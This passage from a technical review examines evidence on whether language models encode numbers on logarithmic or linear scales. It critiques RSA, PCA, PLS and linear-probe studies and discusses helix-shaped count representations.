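Qwen, which Cacioli added after registration, gave a weaker result. The logarithmic hypothesis beat the linear one in all 14 upper layers, but outside the last layer its R² peaked at 0.54 and its rank correlation at 0.79. The last layer reached 0.73 and 0.89, which Cacioli attributes to an artefact of that layer. An R² of 0.54 is below the 0.64 that a noiseless digit-count code would give, so Qwen's result is much weaker evidence of a smooth scale than Llama's. Cacioli suggests that Qwen's smaller hidden states might be responsible, but they are only an eighth smaller. Digit-by-digit tokenization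 alone can't explain the weaker result either, because Mistral also uses it.

Cacioli attributes the logarithmic scale to how often different numbers appear in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n between 1 and 1,000 fell roughly as n^−0.77. According to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, a system with limited capacity should represent the values that occur most often with the finest resolution. If frequency falls roughly as 1/n, the best scale is logarithmic. But the evidence is correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with a different mix of numbers.

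Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four training corpora and examined nine models trained on them. Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed scales. Awad and colleagues first reduced the hidden states to a one-dimensional line, so their result does not replicate the RSA. It does suggest that compression varies from model to model, which makes it seem more likely that the exponent of 0.01 in all three of Cacioli's models came from the fitting procedure.

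RSA can also compare two models without any hypothesis about the scale. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) made this comparison for input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The pattern of distances between number tokens was more similar across pairs of models than the pattern for random pieces of words, although the Phi models matched the others less closely. Different models therefore arrange numbers in similar ways, but the comparison cannot show whether the shared arrangement is logarithmic.

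### Distances around 10 and 100

A follow-up to the 26-number experiment examined two short ranges, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130, each of which contains a digit-count boundary. It covered six models: Llama-3-8B with and without instruction training, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The study used RSA to compare the distances between each model's number representations with two predicted matrices, one containing only logarithmic distances and another that added a fixed amount to the distance between any two numbers on opposite sides of the boundary.

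For numbers between 70 and 130, the logarithmic matrix fitted poorly, and the added step improved the fit at every upper layer of every model. The first two numeric columns give the highest rank correlation for each matrix, and the last gives the average improvement across layers.

| Model | Logarithm only | Logarithm plus step at 100 | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
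| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

In Mistral, the average improvement is nearly as large as the best score with the step, so the logarithm alone must average less than 0.06 across the layers. Yet over the wide range, logarithmic distances scored highest at all 16 layers of the same model.

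A distance matrix based on a linear scale would fit no better, because linear and logarithmic scales predict almost identical distances for numbers between 70 and 130. The low scores are therefore evidence against any smooth scale, not just the logarithmic one.

The boundary at 10 had a much smaller effect, with a step there improving the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.09, partly because the smooth scale already fitted well in that region. Even so, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbours. On a smooth logarithmic scale, it would be only about 5% longer than the average of the other distances between neighbours from 4 to 20.

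Adding a step where the number of digits stays the same improved the fit little or not at all. A step at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, and a step at 150, within the range from 130 to 170, raised the correlation by at most 0.04. Temperatures showed no step between cold and hot. Invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket", which the prompt arranged in order from 1 to 17, showed only a slight step. The models still placed these words on an ordered scale, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in Phi, so an ordered scale does not produce a large step by itself.

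The step at 100 also does not require a change in the number of tokens. Llama uses one token each for 99 and 100, while the other four model families use one more token for 100 than for 99. The two Llama versions still showed larger improvements at 100 than every other model except Phi.

A regression gave a second estimate of the effect. Whether two numbers lie on opposite sides of a boundary explained 5% to 27% of the variance in distance beyond what the logarithm explained. The F-tests were significant at every layer, but they wrongly treat the pairs as independent. The size of the effect and its absence at the control positions are more convincing evidence.

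These results cast doubt on half of the proposed reconciliation, the claim that a logarithmic code is straight enough locally for probes to work. That claim assumes that the hidden states of nearby numbers lie close to a smooth curve, but for numbers between 70 and 130, the distances give little sign of one. Even with the step added, the best rank correlation in any model is 0.68, which accounts for less than half of the variance in the ranks.

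The last digit may account for some of the rest. If the hidden states came from the last token, as in the 26-number experiment, 71, 81, 91 and 101 all end in the same token in most of these models. That would bring the representations of numbers that are ten apart closer together. It would also explain why the two Llama versions, which read each number as a single token, have the highest scores for the logarithm alone.

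A linear probe can still work between 70 and 130. If the jump in the hidden state at 100 and the variation caused by the last digit are both at right angles to the probe's weights, neither affects its output. But then its output would not reflect most of what separates neighbouring numbers, and the shape of the curve from 1 to 1,000 would explain little about why the probe works.

The steps may even contribute to the logarithmic pattern over the wide range, since a code for digit count alone already looks roughly logarithmic.

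### Numbers as strings of digits

The digits can also bring numbers of very different sizes closer together. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, studied this by asking models for judgments instead of measuring their hidden states. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, gave every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 a similarity rating between 0 and 1, for a total of a million ratings per model.

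Marjieh and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One depends on the ratio of the numbers. The other is the Levenshtein (edit) distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The edit distance is 1 between 100 and 200, and also between 100 and 101.

Averaged over the six models, numerical distance alone had an R² of 0.61, edit distance alone 0.21, and the two together 0.73. When the prompt wrapped the numbers in "str()", which marks text in programming, the R² for edit distance rose to 0.31 and the R² for numerical distance fell to 0.41. With "int()", which marks whole numbers, the R² for edit distance fell to 0.16.

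The numerical distance in this work is not the one in the Weber matrix. Its formula is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero. This equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It gives 0.9 for 1 and 10 and 0.99 for 1 and 100, whereas on a logarithmic scale the second distance is twice the first. The ratings therefore support a dependence on ratios, but they do not place the numbers along a logarithmic line.

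Replacing this ratio-based distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the combined R² from 0.73 to 0.57. Unlike |x − y|, the ratio-based distance levels off for dissimilar numbers. This suits ratings that cannot go below 0 and could explain some of the higher R². A version of |x − y| that also levels off would have been a fairer comparison.

Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the end of the rating prompt. One predicted the numerical distance between the two numbers in the prompt and the other predicted their edit distance, rather than the value of either number. The numerical probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances have a correlation of 0.27 with each other, so even a perfect numerical probe's predictions would correlate somewhat with edit distance. The mixing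 of the two distances is clearer in the edit-distance probe, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

The mixture can lead to wrong answers. In one task, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, with a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. The 685 tube shares more digits with the target but is much further from it in value. Over thousands of such three-digit problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

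Cacioli argues that the checks on digit count, tokenization and word frequency address the concern about strings. But none of them tests edit distance, so they would miss a tendency for 100 and 200 to lie close together because the numerals share two zeros.

The jump at 100 could also reflect edit distance, since going from 99 to 100 takes three edits, while going from 149 to 150 takes two. The leading digit changes as well. Numbers from 70 to 99 start with 7, 8 or 9, and numbers from 100 to 130 start with 1. In the control range from 130 to 170, all the numbers start with 1. The jump could therefore come from the change in leading digit and not from the additional digit. A control around 200 would help to separate the two, because 199 and 200 have different leading digits but the same number of digits.

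### The precision test

Cacioli also tested how the distance between the representations of neighbouring numbers changes as the numbers grow. Under efficient coding, small numbers should have the finest resolution because they are the most common. Cacioli predicted that precision, the inverse of that distance, falls with magnitude.

For consecutive numbers, a logarithmic scale predicts the opposite. The distance from n to n + 1 is log(1 + 1/n), which shrinks roughly as 1/n. The step from 1 to 2 is about 70 times as long as the step from 100 to 101, so its inverse is about 1/70 as large. The error comes from defining precision as the inverse of distance. If the noise is the same, neighbours that lie further apart are easier to distinguish, so a longer distance means finer resolution, but the formula turns it into lower precision. The follow-up on digit-count boundaries instead treats the long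 step from 9 to 10 as a peak in resolution.

The 26 numbers are not consecutive, which changes the prediction again. They go up by 1 at first, then mostly by 10, and by as much as 300 at the end. The table shows the inverse distance each scale predicts for some of the steps.

| Step | Logarithmic distance (base 10) | Inverse distance, logarithmic scale | Inverse distance, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|
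| 1 to 2 | 0.301 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 1 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.176 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| 90 to 100 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 to 150 | 0.176 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| 700 to 1,000 | 0.155 | 6.5 | 0.003 |

On a logarithmic scale, the inverse distance rises as the numbers approach 10, drops, rises again as they approach 100, and drops again. Its rank correlation with magnitude over all 25 steps is −0.09, so there is practically no trend. On a linear scale, the inverse distance never rises and ends up 300 times smaller than it started. With this set of numbers, a steady fall in "precision" would therefore be a sign of a linear scale.

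The measured values fell significantly at 31 of Llama's 33 layers, counting the input embeddings as a layer. They showed no consistent fall in Mistral and no significant fall at any of Qwen's 29 layers. The hypothesis failed its registered test, and Cacioli reports it as a null result. But a logarithmic scale predicts no trend, so the Mistral and Qwen results are not evidence against one. Llama's result is more puzzling because its distances fit the logarithm so well overall, though that fit is weak evidence about neighbours, which make up only 25 of the 325 pairs.

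Cacioli then adjusted the precision values for the size of each logarithmic step and found them nearly flat in all models. Cacioli calls this analysis exploratory and explains that the adjustment should remove the decline that logarithmic spacing causes. But the sizes of the logarithmic steps in this set show almost no trend, so adjusting for them seems unlikely to flatten a real decline in Llama.

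### Spacing and noise

How accurately a decoder can distinguish neighbouring numbers depends on the distance between their hidden states relative to the noise in those states. If the hidden states for 500 and 501 are a distance of 1 apart, they are easy to distinguish when each varies by 0.1 from one occasion to the next, but not when each varies by 5. RSA on averaged hidden states measures only the distance, so it cannot show by itself how accurately a decoder can recover a number.

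In April 2026, a further analysis used the data from the 26-number experiment to estimate the noise. It measured the spread of each number's five hidden states per layer, one for each carrier sentence. In people and animals, the noise in estimates of quantity typically grows in proportion to the quantity. In both versions of Llama-3-8B and in Mistral, the spread along the direction that tracks magnitude instead fell roughly as n^−0.19, and it did not increase in any of the 16 upper layers of any of the three models.

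At that rate, the spread at 1,000 is about 27% of the spread at 1. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 999 to 1,000 is nearly 700 times shorter than the step from 1 to 2, so spacing divided by noise still falls by a factor of almost 190. A decoder that estimated log n and converted it back would have an absolute error that grows as n^0.81, only slightly slower than the growth in proportion to n that constant noise would give. For the absolute error to stay the same from 1 to 1,000, the noise would have to fall as 1/n.

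The spread also fell much less outside the magnitude direction. Across all dimensions the exponent was −0.04, and correcting for differences between the sentences brought it to −0.007, which means the spread hardly changed. A number's frequency in text predicted its spread well (correlation 0.84). Common numbers occur in more kinds of sentence, so a model may adjust their hidden states more to the context.

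This spread comes from differences between the carrier sentences, since a language model produces the same hidden state whenever it reads the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The spread would not affect a probe trained and tested on a single fixed sentence, which could distinguish numbers whose hidden states are very close together. A probe that had to work in any sentence would have to handle much more variation than five similar sentences can show.

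Research on human number sense has a similar ambiguity. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, explains that two accounts predict the same behaviour when people compare quantities. The mental scale could be logarithmic with constant noise, or linear with noise that grows with the quantity. Under both accounts, doubling two quantities while keeping their difference the same makes them half as easy to tell apart. Dehaene doubted that behaviour alone could show which account is right and turned to recordings from monkey neurons, whose responses had a constant width on a logarithmic scale.

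Researchers can measure the spacing and the spread separately in hidden states. In Llama and Mistral, the spacing over the wide range is far from linear and the spread does not grow with the number, so neither measurement fits the account that combines linear spacing with growing noise.

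## Studies that project hidden states onto a line or curve

Projection studies give each number a position on a single line through the space of hidden states, then examine the order and spacing of the positions. This discards most of the differences between hidden states, whereas RSA uses all of them. The results depend heavily on the choice of line.

### How PCA and PLS choose a line

Principal component analysis (PCA) and partial least squares (PLS) both find a unit vector u and place each number at the position h·u, where h is its hidden state. PCA uses the first principal component, the direction along which the positions vary most, which is computed without using the numbers' values. The share of the total variance along this direction is the explained variance, which would be 100% if the hidden states lay on a straight line.

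PLS also needs a target y for each number. It chooses the direction whose positions have the greatest covariance with the target, which works out as

u ∝ Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) hᵢ

where ȳ is the average target. The formula adds up the hidden states of numbers with above-average targets and subtracts those of numbers with below-average targets. Numbers far from the average count most.

One-component PLS is a linear probe, but it can miss a linear readout that an ordinary probe would find. It maximises covariance, which depends on variance as well as correlation, so it gives little weight to a direction with little variance, even if that direction predicts the target perfectly. In the earlier two-coordinate state, (log₁₀ x, 0.0001x), with x sampled log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000, an unpenalised probe recovers x exactly from the second coordinate. PLS with x as its target gives the first coordinate 30 times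 as much weight as the second, and its R² is 0.62, no better than the logarithm alone.

### Number lines around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues applied both methods to six models. Their test numbers formed one group from 1 to 20 and further groups of 40 around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt contained three random numbers, each copied across an equals sign, as in "85=85", followed by a test number and a final equals sign. They recorded the hidden state at that final sign and kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

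They scored each line in two ways. The monotonicity score is the Spearman correlation between the numbers and their positions, so it is 1 if the line keeps the numbers in perfect order. The scaling index, β, describes the spacing. It comes from averaging the positions in each group and fitting the gaps between successive averages with the formula

gap i = α·βⁱ

The numbers in each group are about ten times as large as those in the group before, so the gaps between groups are equal on a logarithmic scale (β = 1) and grow tenfold at each step on a linear scale (β = 10). A β below 1 means the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one. If positions follow a power law xᵖ, then β = 10ᵖ, so β = 2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

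| Model | PCA: order | PCA: index | PCA: explained variance | PLS: order | PLS: index | PLS: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 44% | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 31% | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 35% | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.68 |
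| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 48% | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.73 |

The PLS index is higher in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals the compression and that linear probes such as PLS may hide it. Their index supports a weaker claim, because in four of the six models the PLS index still corresponds to an exponent below 0.5, which is closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. Only Mistral's PLS line reaches the linear value of 10, and that estimate is very rough, with a standard deviation of 8.28.

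The R² values of the PLS lines, which range from 0.67 to 0.81, do not indicate a linear scale either. A perfectly logarithmic line would have an R² of 0.68 for the raw values if the largest group were the one around 10,000.

The formula for u explains why PLS tends to stretch the scale. With groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the average target is about 2,800. The largest group is about 7,200 above that average and the other three are 1,800 to 2,800 below it, so the PLS direction points from the three smaller groups towards the largest. Any feature that distinguishes numbers around 10,000 from the rest lengthens the last gap, even if it has nothing to do with size.

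In an extreme case, each group could have its own coordinate, and the distances between groups would carry no information about scale. PLS would still place the groups at positions proportional to their targets, giving an index of 10 for raw values and 1 for logarithms. A line fitted to raw values is therefore poor evidence about the spacing in the model's hidden states.

A control with random letter strings complicates this explanation. AlQuabeh and colleagues read each string as a number in base 26, so every extra letter made the possible values 26 times as large. The PLS indices for letters were still only 0.88 to 1.62, so a steep target evidently does not stretch every set of hidden states. The hidden states for numbers may contain more variation that grows with the value, or features that distinguish the largest group. The letter values are also noisier, since two strings of the same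 length can have very different values.

The PCA and PLS results can also come from different layers, which weakens the comparison. AlQuabeh and colleagues report each PCA result for the layer with the highest explained variance and each PLS result for the layer with the highest R². The two Pythia results, for example, come from layers 8 and 1. Part of the difference between the PCA and PLS results may therefore be due to the layer rather than the method.

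### Size or length

A code for digit count alone could look logarithmic here, as it could in RSA. Each group spans a digit-count boundary, so the average digit counts for the first four groups would be about 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. These averages are equally spaced, which gives an index of about 1. Even if numbers with the same digit count were ordered at random, the monotonicity score would be about 0.95. Mistral's PCA line has an index of 1.05 and a score of 0.96, almost exactly what a code for digit count alone would produce.

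The order of the numbers within each group would be more informative. On a smooth scale, 1,001 would fall below 1,020, and there would be no jump between 999 and 1,000. A single score over all groups doesn't show whether either is true, because it mostly reflects the differences between groups.

The letter strings test the role of length, since they vary in length but have no numerical size. The PCA lines for letters in Pythia and Mistral both had a monotonicity score of 0.89. Pythia's line had an index of 0.53, practically the same as its line for numbers, and Mistral's had an index of 0.60. Length alone can therefore produce an ordered, compressed line in these two models. In the other four models, the letter lines were poorly ordered, with scores from 0.11 to 0.57.

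AlQuabeh and colleagues emphasise that one component explained 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers and only 16% to 24% for letters. This is weak evidence of a number line, because the numbers from 981 to 1,020 share most of their digits, whereas two random four-letter strings usually have little in common. Replacing each digit with a fixed letter would have been a closer control. Even for numbers, the component left 40% to 69% of the variance unexplained.

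Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Its PCA line barely kept the numbers in order, scoring 0.41, below the 0.56 for its letter line. A PLS line in the same model scored 0.93. The hidden states therefore contain the order, but not along the direction of greatest variance at the layer where that direction dominates most. The PCA line's index of 1.14 means little, because spacing is hard to interpret when the numbers are out of order.

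AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. They fitted PLS to the hidden states at the question mark, before the model had produced a number. For birth years, Llama-3.1-8B had a monotonicity score of 0.84 and an index of 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But the index has a different meaning here, because they divided the answers into four equally sized groups instead of groups around powers of ten. If the groups contained equal numbers of people and most of the people were born recently, the gaps between groups would shrink even on a linear scale. A logarithm is also nearly straight over a few centuries of birth years. The same model's monotonicity score for populations was only 0.63, and Llama-3.2-1B's score for birth years was 0.03.

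### When size is not the main direction

Earlier PCA work suggested that the direction of greatest variance need not be a number line. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) examined numerals and number words in ALBERT, an older and smaller language model. The numerals and words formed separate clusters. Values generally increased along the same direction in both, but the difference between numerals and words, such as "7" and "seven", was another major source of variance.

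A single unusual item can also determine the main direction. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, applied PCA to the digits 0 to 9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first component mostly separated 0 from the other digits. The second captured the order, with a correlation of about 0.81 with the digits' values. The problem also affects linear probes. When Singh fitted probes to nine digits at a time and tested them on the tenth, their R² fell below zero in some middle layers, where 0 distorted the fit most.

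An ordered line can also represent rank without size. In the same work, Singh trained small transformers to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, which had ranks but no sizes. At the point in training when the 15-item model generalised best to distant pairs, positions on the first component had a correlation of 0.96 with rank. Singh shows mathematically why this can happen. If a fixed linear readout decides every comparison and training penalises long vectors, the arrangement that minimises the penalty is a straight line with equal gaps. In practice, the gaps were wider at the ends, where the items took part in fewer comparisons.

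The result also depends on which numbers are included. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined GPT-J, an older open model that reads each integer from 0 to 360 as a single token. For the numbers from 0 to 99, position on the first component after the model's first layer was close to a linear function of the number. This scale is not logarithmic, since a logarithm from 1 to 99 would depart from the straight line between its endpoints by up to 46% of its total rise. When the numbers ran up to 360, position on the first component jumped sharply at 100.

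The line found in GPT-J and the lines found around powers of ten may both reflect the numbers' digits. The tens digit is an obvious source of variation among numbers from 0 to 99, and it rises in equal steps. Numbers near successive powers of ten differ most in digit count, which rises with the logarithm of the number. PCA could therefore find a linear scale in the first sample and a logarithmic scale in the second, even within the same model.

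A number can be recoverable from embeddings without accounting for most of their variance. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues tested embeddings from major providers' models in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*. Linear models reconstructed the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, while principal components explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. Accuracy fell as the numbers gained decimal places.

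### Training text and task

If compression comes from the rarity of large numbers in text, it should vary with a model's training data, as Awad and colleagues found in their nine models. For each of the four training corpora, they fitted the number of times an integer N appears with the formula

count(N) ∝ N^α

A more negative α, which means that large numbers are relatively rarer, was associated with a more compressed PCA line. Models with less compressed lines were also better at comparing numbers, as measured by which answer they assigned a higher probability.

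Models trained on the same corpus share the same α, so the nine models provide only four values of the frequency measure and are not nine independent tests. The corpora could also differ in quality, or the models in size or tokenizer, and these differences might affect both the number line and the accuracy of comparisons. Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

The direction that represents size also depends on the task. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. In the model trained further on mathematics, the main components for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. A line fitted to numbers in one kind of sentence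 could therefore miss most of the variation in another.

The arrangement of the numbers changed much less. After rotating, shifting and rescaling the points for one task to match those for another, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of 0.010. Shuffling the numbers raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273. Linear combinations of components from different tasks were also highly correlated, typically at 0.80 to 0.90. These correlations are less persuasive than the comparison with shuffled numbers, because it is fairly easy to find a linear map between two arrangements of only nine numbers.

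In sentences about odd and even numbers, the same model separated odd from even along a direction at 88.8° to the one for size, so this difference could have almost no effect on a probe for size.

### Curves that linear probes can read

A number line can depart from an even scale by having unevenly spaced points along a straight line, as on a logarithmic scale, or by bending through several dimensions. Logarithmic spacing along a straight line rules out an exact linear readout of the number x, but a curve allows one if position along some direction increases at a constant rate with x.

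A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, has such a direction. Let the hidden state be

h(x) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T), x/T)

where T is the number of steps in one full turn. Multiplying the last coordinate by T returns x exactly, however large x becomes. Distances behave very differently. Two values half a turn apart are 2.06 apart in the space, while two values a full turn apart are separated by only 1. A probe would suggest a perfectly linear code, but the distances do not even increase steadily with the difference between the numbers.

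In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a curve of this kind in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters have appeared since the last line break. No token contains that count, so the model must compute it from the lengths of the tokens it has read.

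A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the count lies along a single line. When they averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each of the 150 counts and applied PCA, they needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

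They also found ten features, each active over a different range of counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones. This resembles the loss of resolution on a logarithmic scale. Yet a single probe recovers the count well from 1 to 150, which Cacioli's idea of local linearity could not fully explain.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve suits the task better than a straight line. First, a curve can separate neighbouring counts without very large values. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, the largest would have to lie very far out, and the model rescales its hidden states before further processing, which squeezes distant points on the line together. Second, the model must compare the current count with the width of the line of text. An attention head, a component that passes information between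 tokens, rotates the curves for count and width so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, which lets the head respond strongly just before the line of text is full. This rotation would not be possible in a single dimension, which allows only stretching and shifting.

Two interventions by Gurnee and colleagues show that the model uses the curve. First, they removed the main components of the average states from one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They compared it with removing a random subspace of the same size. Second, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average state for 42 with the average state for other counts. Replacing it only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Both interventions affected several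 dimensions at once, so they do not show whether the model uses the direction that the linear probe reads.

A similar curve exists in an open model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained a probe for the character count at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe, at layer 5, had an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. At that layer, three principal components held 96.8% of the variance among the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150. As the count increased, these averages rotated in the plane of two components and rose almost steadily along the third. The third component could explain how a linear probe works on a curved representation.

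The 96.8% figure applies to averages, which leave out the variation among tokens with the same count. Todd and colleagues also fitted an ideal helix to individual tokens in three dimensions, and it explained 69% of the variance. Removing the three main components sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to bring the hidden states closer to the ideal helix, without any training on where to put line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Although the original model needs the helix coordinates for this task, copying only the improved coordinates into it reduced the error to just 12.9, so the training must also have changed something else that lowered the error.

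In other cases, no single direction works well over the whole range. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The hidden states for average values from 300 to 700 formed a clearly bent curve. Logarithmic spacing could not produce that bend, because it changes only the gaps between points on a line.

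A set of linear classifiers could still identify which of nine average values the list had, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a classifier trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, which is convincing only if they adjusted the classifier's threshold for each new pair. A fixed threshold between 300 and 350 would put 350 and 400 on the same side even if the hidden states lay on a straight line.

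Their intervention provides better evidence. They moved final-layer hidden states for an average of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. Halfway along, the model should have predicted numbers centred on 500 with the original spread of 100, but its predictions became much more spread out. When they moved the hidden states along the curve instead, the average changed while the spread stayed close to 100. So a direction that separates small values from large ones can be a poor guide to how the model represents the values in between.

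These results concern quantities that the model computes. A character count has no digits, so its representation cannot copy the digits of a numeral or jump at 100 because the written number becomes longer. A numeral's digits are in the input, and the model may keep them separate instead of combining them into a single size. The helix for character counts therefore shows that curvature and linear recovery can occur together, but it does not show that the model encodes the numeral 100 in the same way as a count of 100 characters.

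Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent columns in a table and numerals in web text. For columns, probes had an accuracy of at least 0.98, and one component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages. For numerals, the target was the whole-number part of log₁₀ x, which for whole numbers is the number of digits minus one. Here it took four or five components to explain 90% of the variance, and the averages showed no clear order.

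The probes for numerals also did much worse on held-out examples (R² of 0.54 to 0.69) than on training examples (above 0.93). AlQuabeh and colleagues, by contrast, found well-ordered lines in most of their models. Their prompts all had the same form, whereas numbers in web text can be years, prices or page numbers, and those differences may separate the hidden states more than length does.

A large first component can be misleading here too. Bracket depth, the number of open brackets around a token, also had over 90% of its variance on one component. But in Gemma-2-2B, that component mostly separated tokens outside all brackets (depth 0) from the rest, much as 0 dominated Singh's analysis of digits. The averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical.

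For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's values on the three main components with those of a token with a different label. Probe scores fell sharply, while changing the values along three random directions usually made almost no difference. Since the components came from differences between the averages for each label, a probe for those labels was likely to depend on them. Unlike the line-break experiments, the test did not examine the model's output, so it does not show that the model uses these directions.

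## Linear probes that predict a number's value

Unlike PCA, a linear probe needs a target to predict. What a successful probe shows about how the model encodes numbers depends on whether that target is the number's value, x, or its logarithm, log x.

Researchers decoded numbers in this way before large language models became common. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that GloVe and word2vec, two simple methods for building word vectors, captured magnitude accurately for numbers up to 1,000. Vectors built from single characters were more precise, while BERT, which splits words into pieces, was less precise. The main evidence that large language models encode numbers linearly comes from the probes of Zhu and colleagues.

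### Addition problems with two to ten digits

In a paper at the COLING conference in January 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B questions such as "What is the sum of 2936 and 3519?" The two numbers in each question have the same length, from two to ten digits, and there are 1,000 questions for each length. Ridge probes at each layer predicted the first number, the second number and the model's own answer.

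The predictions for the input numbers correlated very highly with the target at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. In an earlier version of the paper, *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (2024), Zhu and colleagues counted only exact matches, which made up less than 5% of predictions at every layer of the two Llama models. Subtraction problems gave similar results.

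For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with 256 hidden units. These did no better than the linear probes and often slightly worse. Such a network can approximate a linear probe, so a lower score must come from its training and not from the hidden states. For Llama-2-7B, overfitting is likely because the probe has over a million weights and only 7,200 training examples. The comparison gives no evidence that a nonlinear probe would do better, but a better-suited one might.

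### The target was the logarithm

The probes in all of these experiments were trained to predict log₂ x. Zhu and colleagues define the probe this way, and their appendices contain no probe for raw values. They used logarithms to keep the calculation stable, because the numbers span such a wide range that fitting them directly could give erroneous results. They converted predictions back into ordinary numbers only to count how many were exact or within 1%, so the correlations and R² values measure how well the probes predict the logarithm.

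"Linearly" in the paper's title therefore means that log x has a linear readout, which is what a logarithmic scale would produce. The result even counts against the simplest linear code, in which the hidden states contain x along one direction and no other information about the number. Under that code, a linear probe for log₂ x could not have an R² above about 0.30, the squared correlation between x and log x over this mix of lengths. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions and might contain x as well as log x, but a probe for log x cannot show whether they do.

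Other researchers correctly describe the probes' target as the logarithm of the number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) do so in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* places the linear encoding "in log-space".

Cacioli mistakenly writes that Zhu and colleagues found linear target functions to predict probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones. Zhu and colleagues used only one target, so they made no such comparison. This mistake creates most of the contradiction that Cacioli's proposal is meant to resolve. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that numbers lie at roughly logarithmic positions along a line, and Zhu and colleagues found that a linear function of the hidden state gives the number's logarithm. These findings are compatible even without local linearity.

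Cacioli's own ridge probe, which had far more weights than numbers to fit, does not test recovery either.

### Why a high R² can go with imprecise recovery

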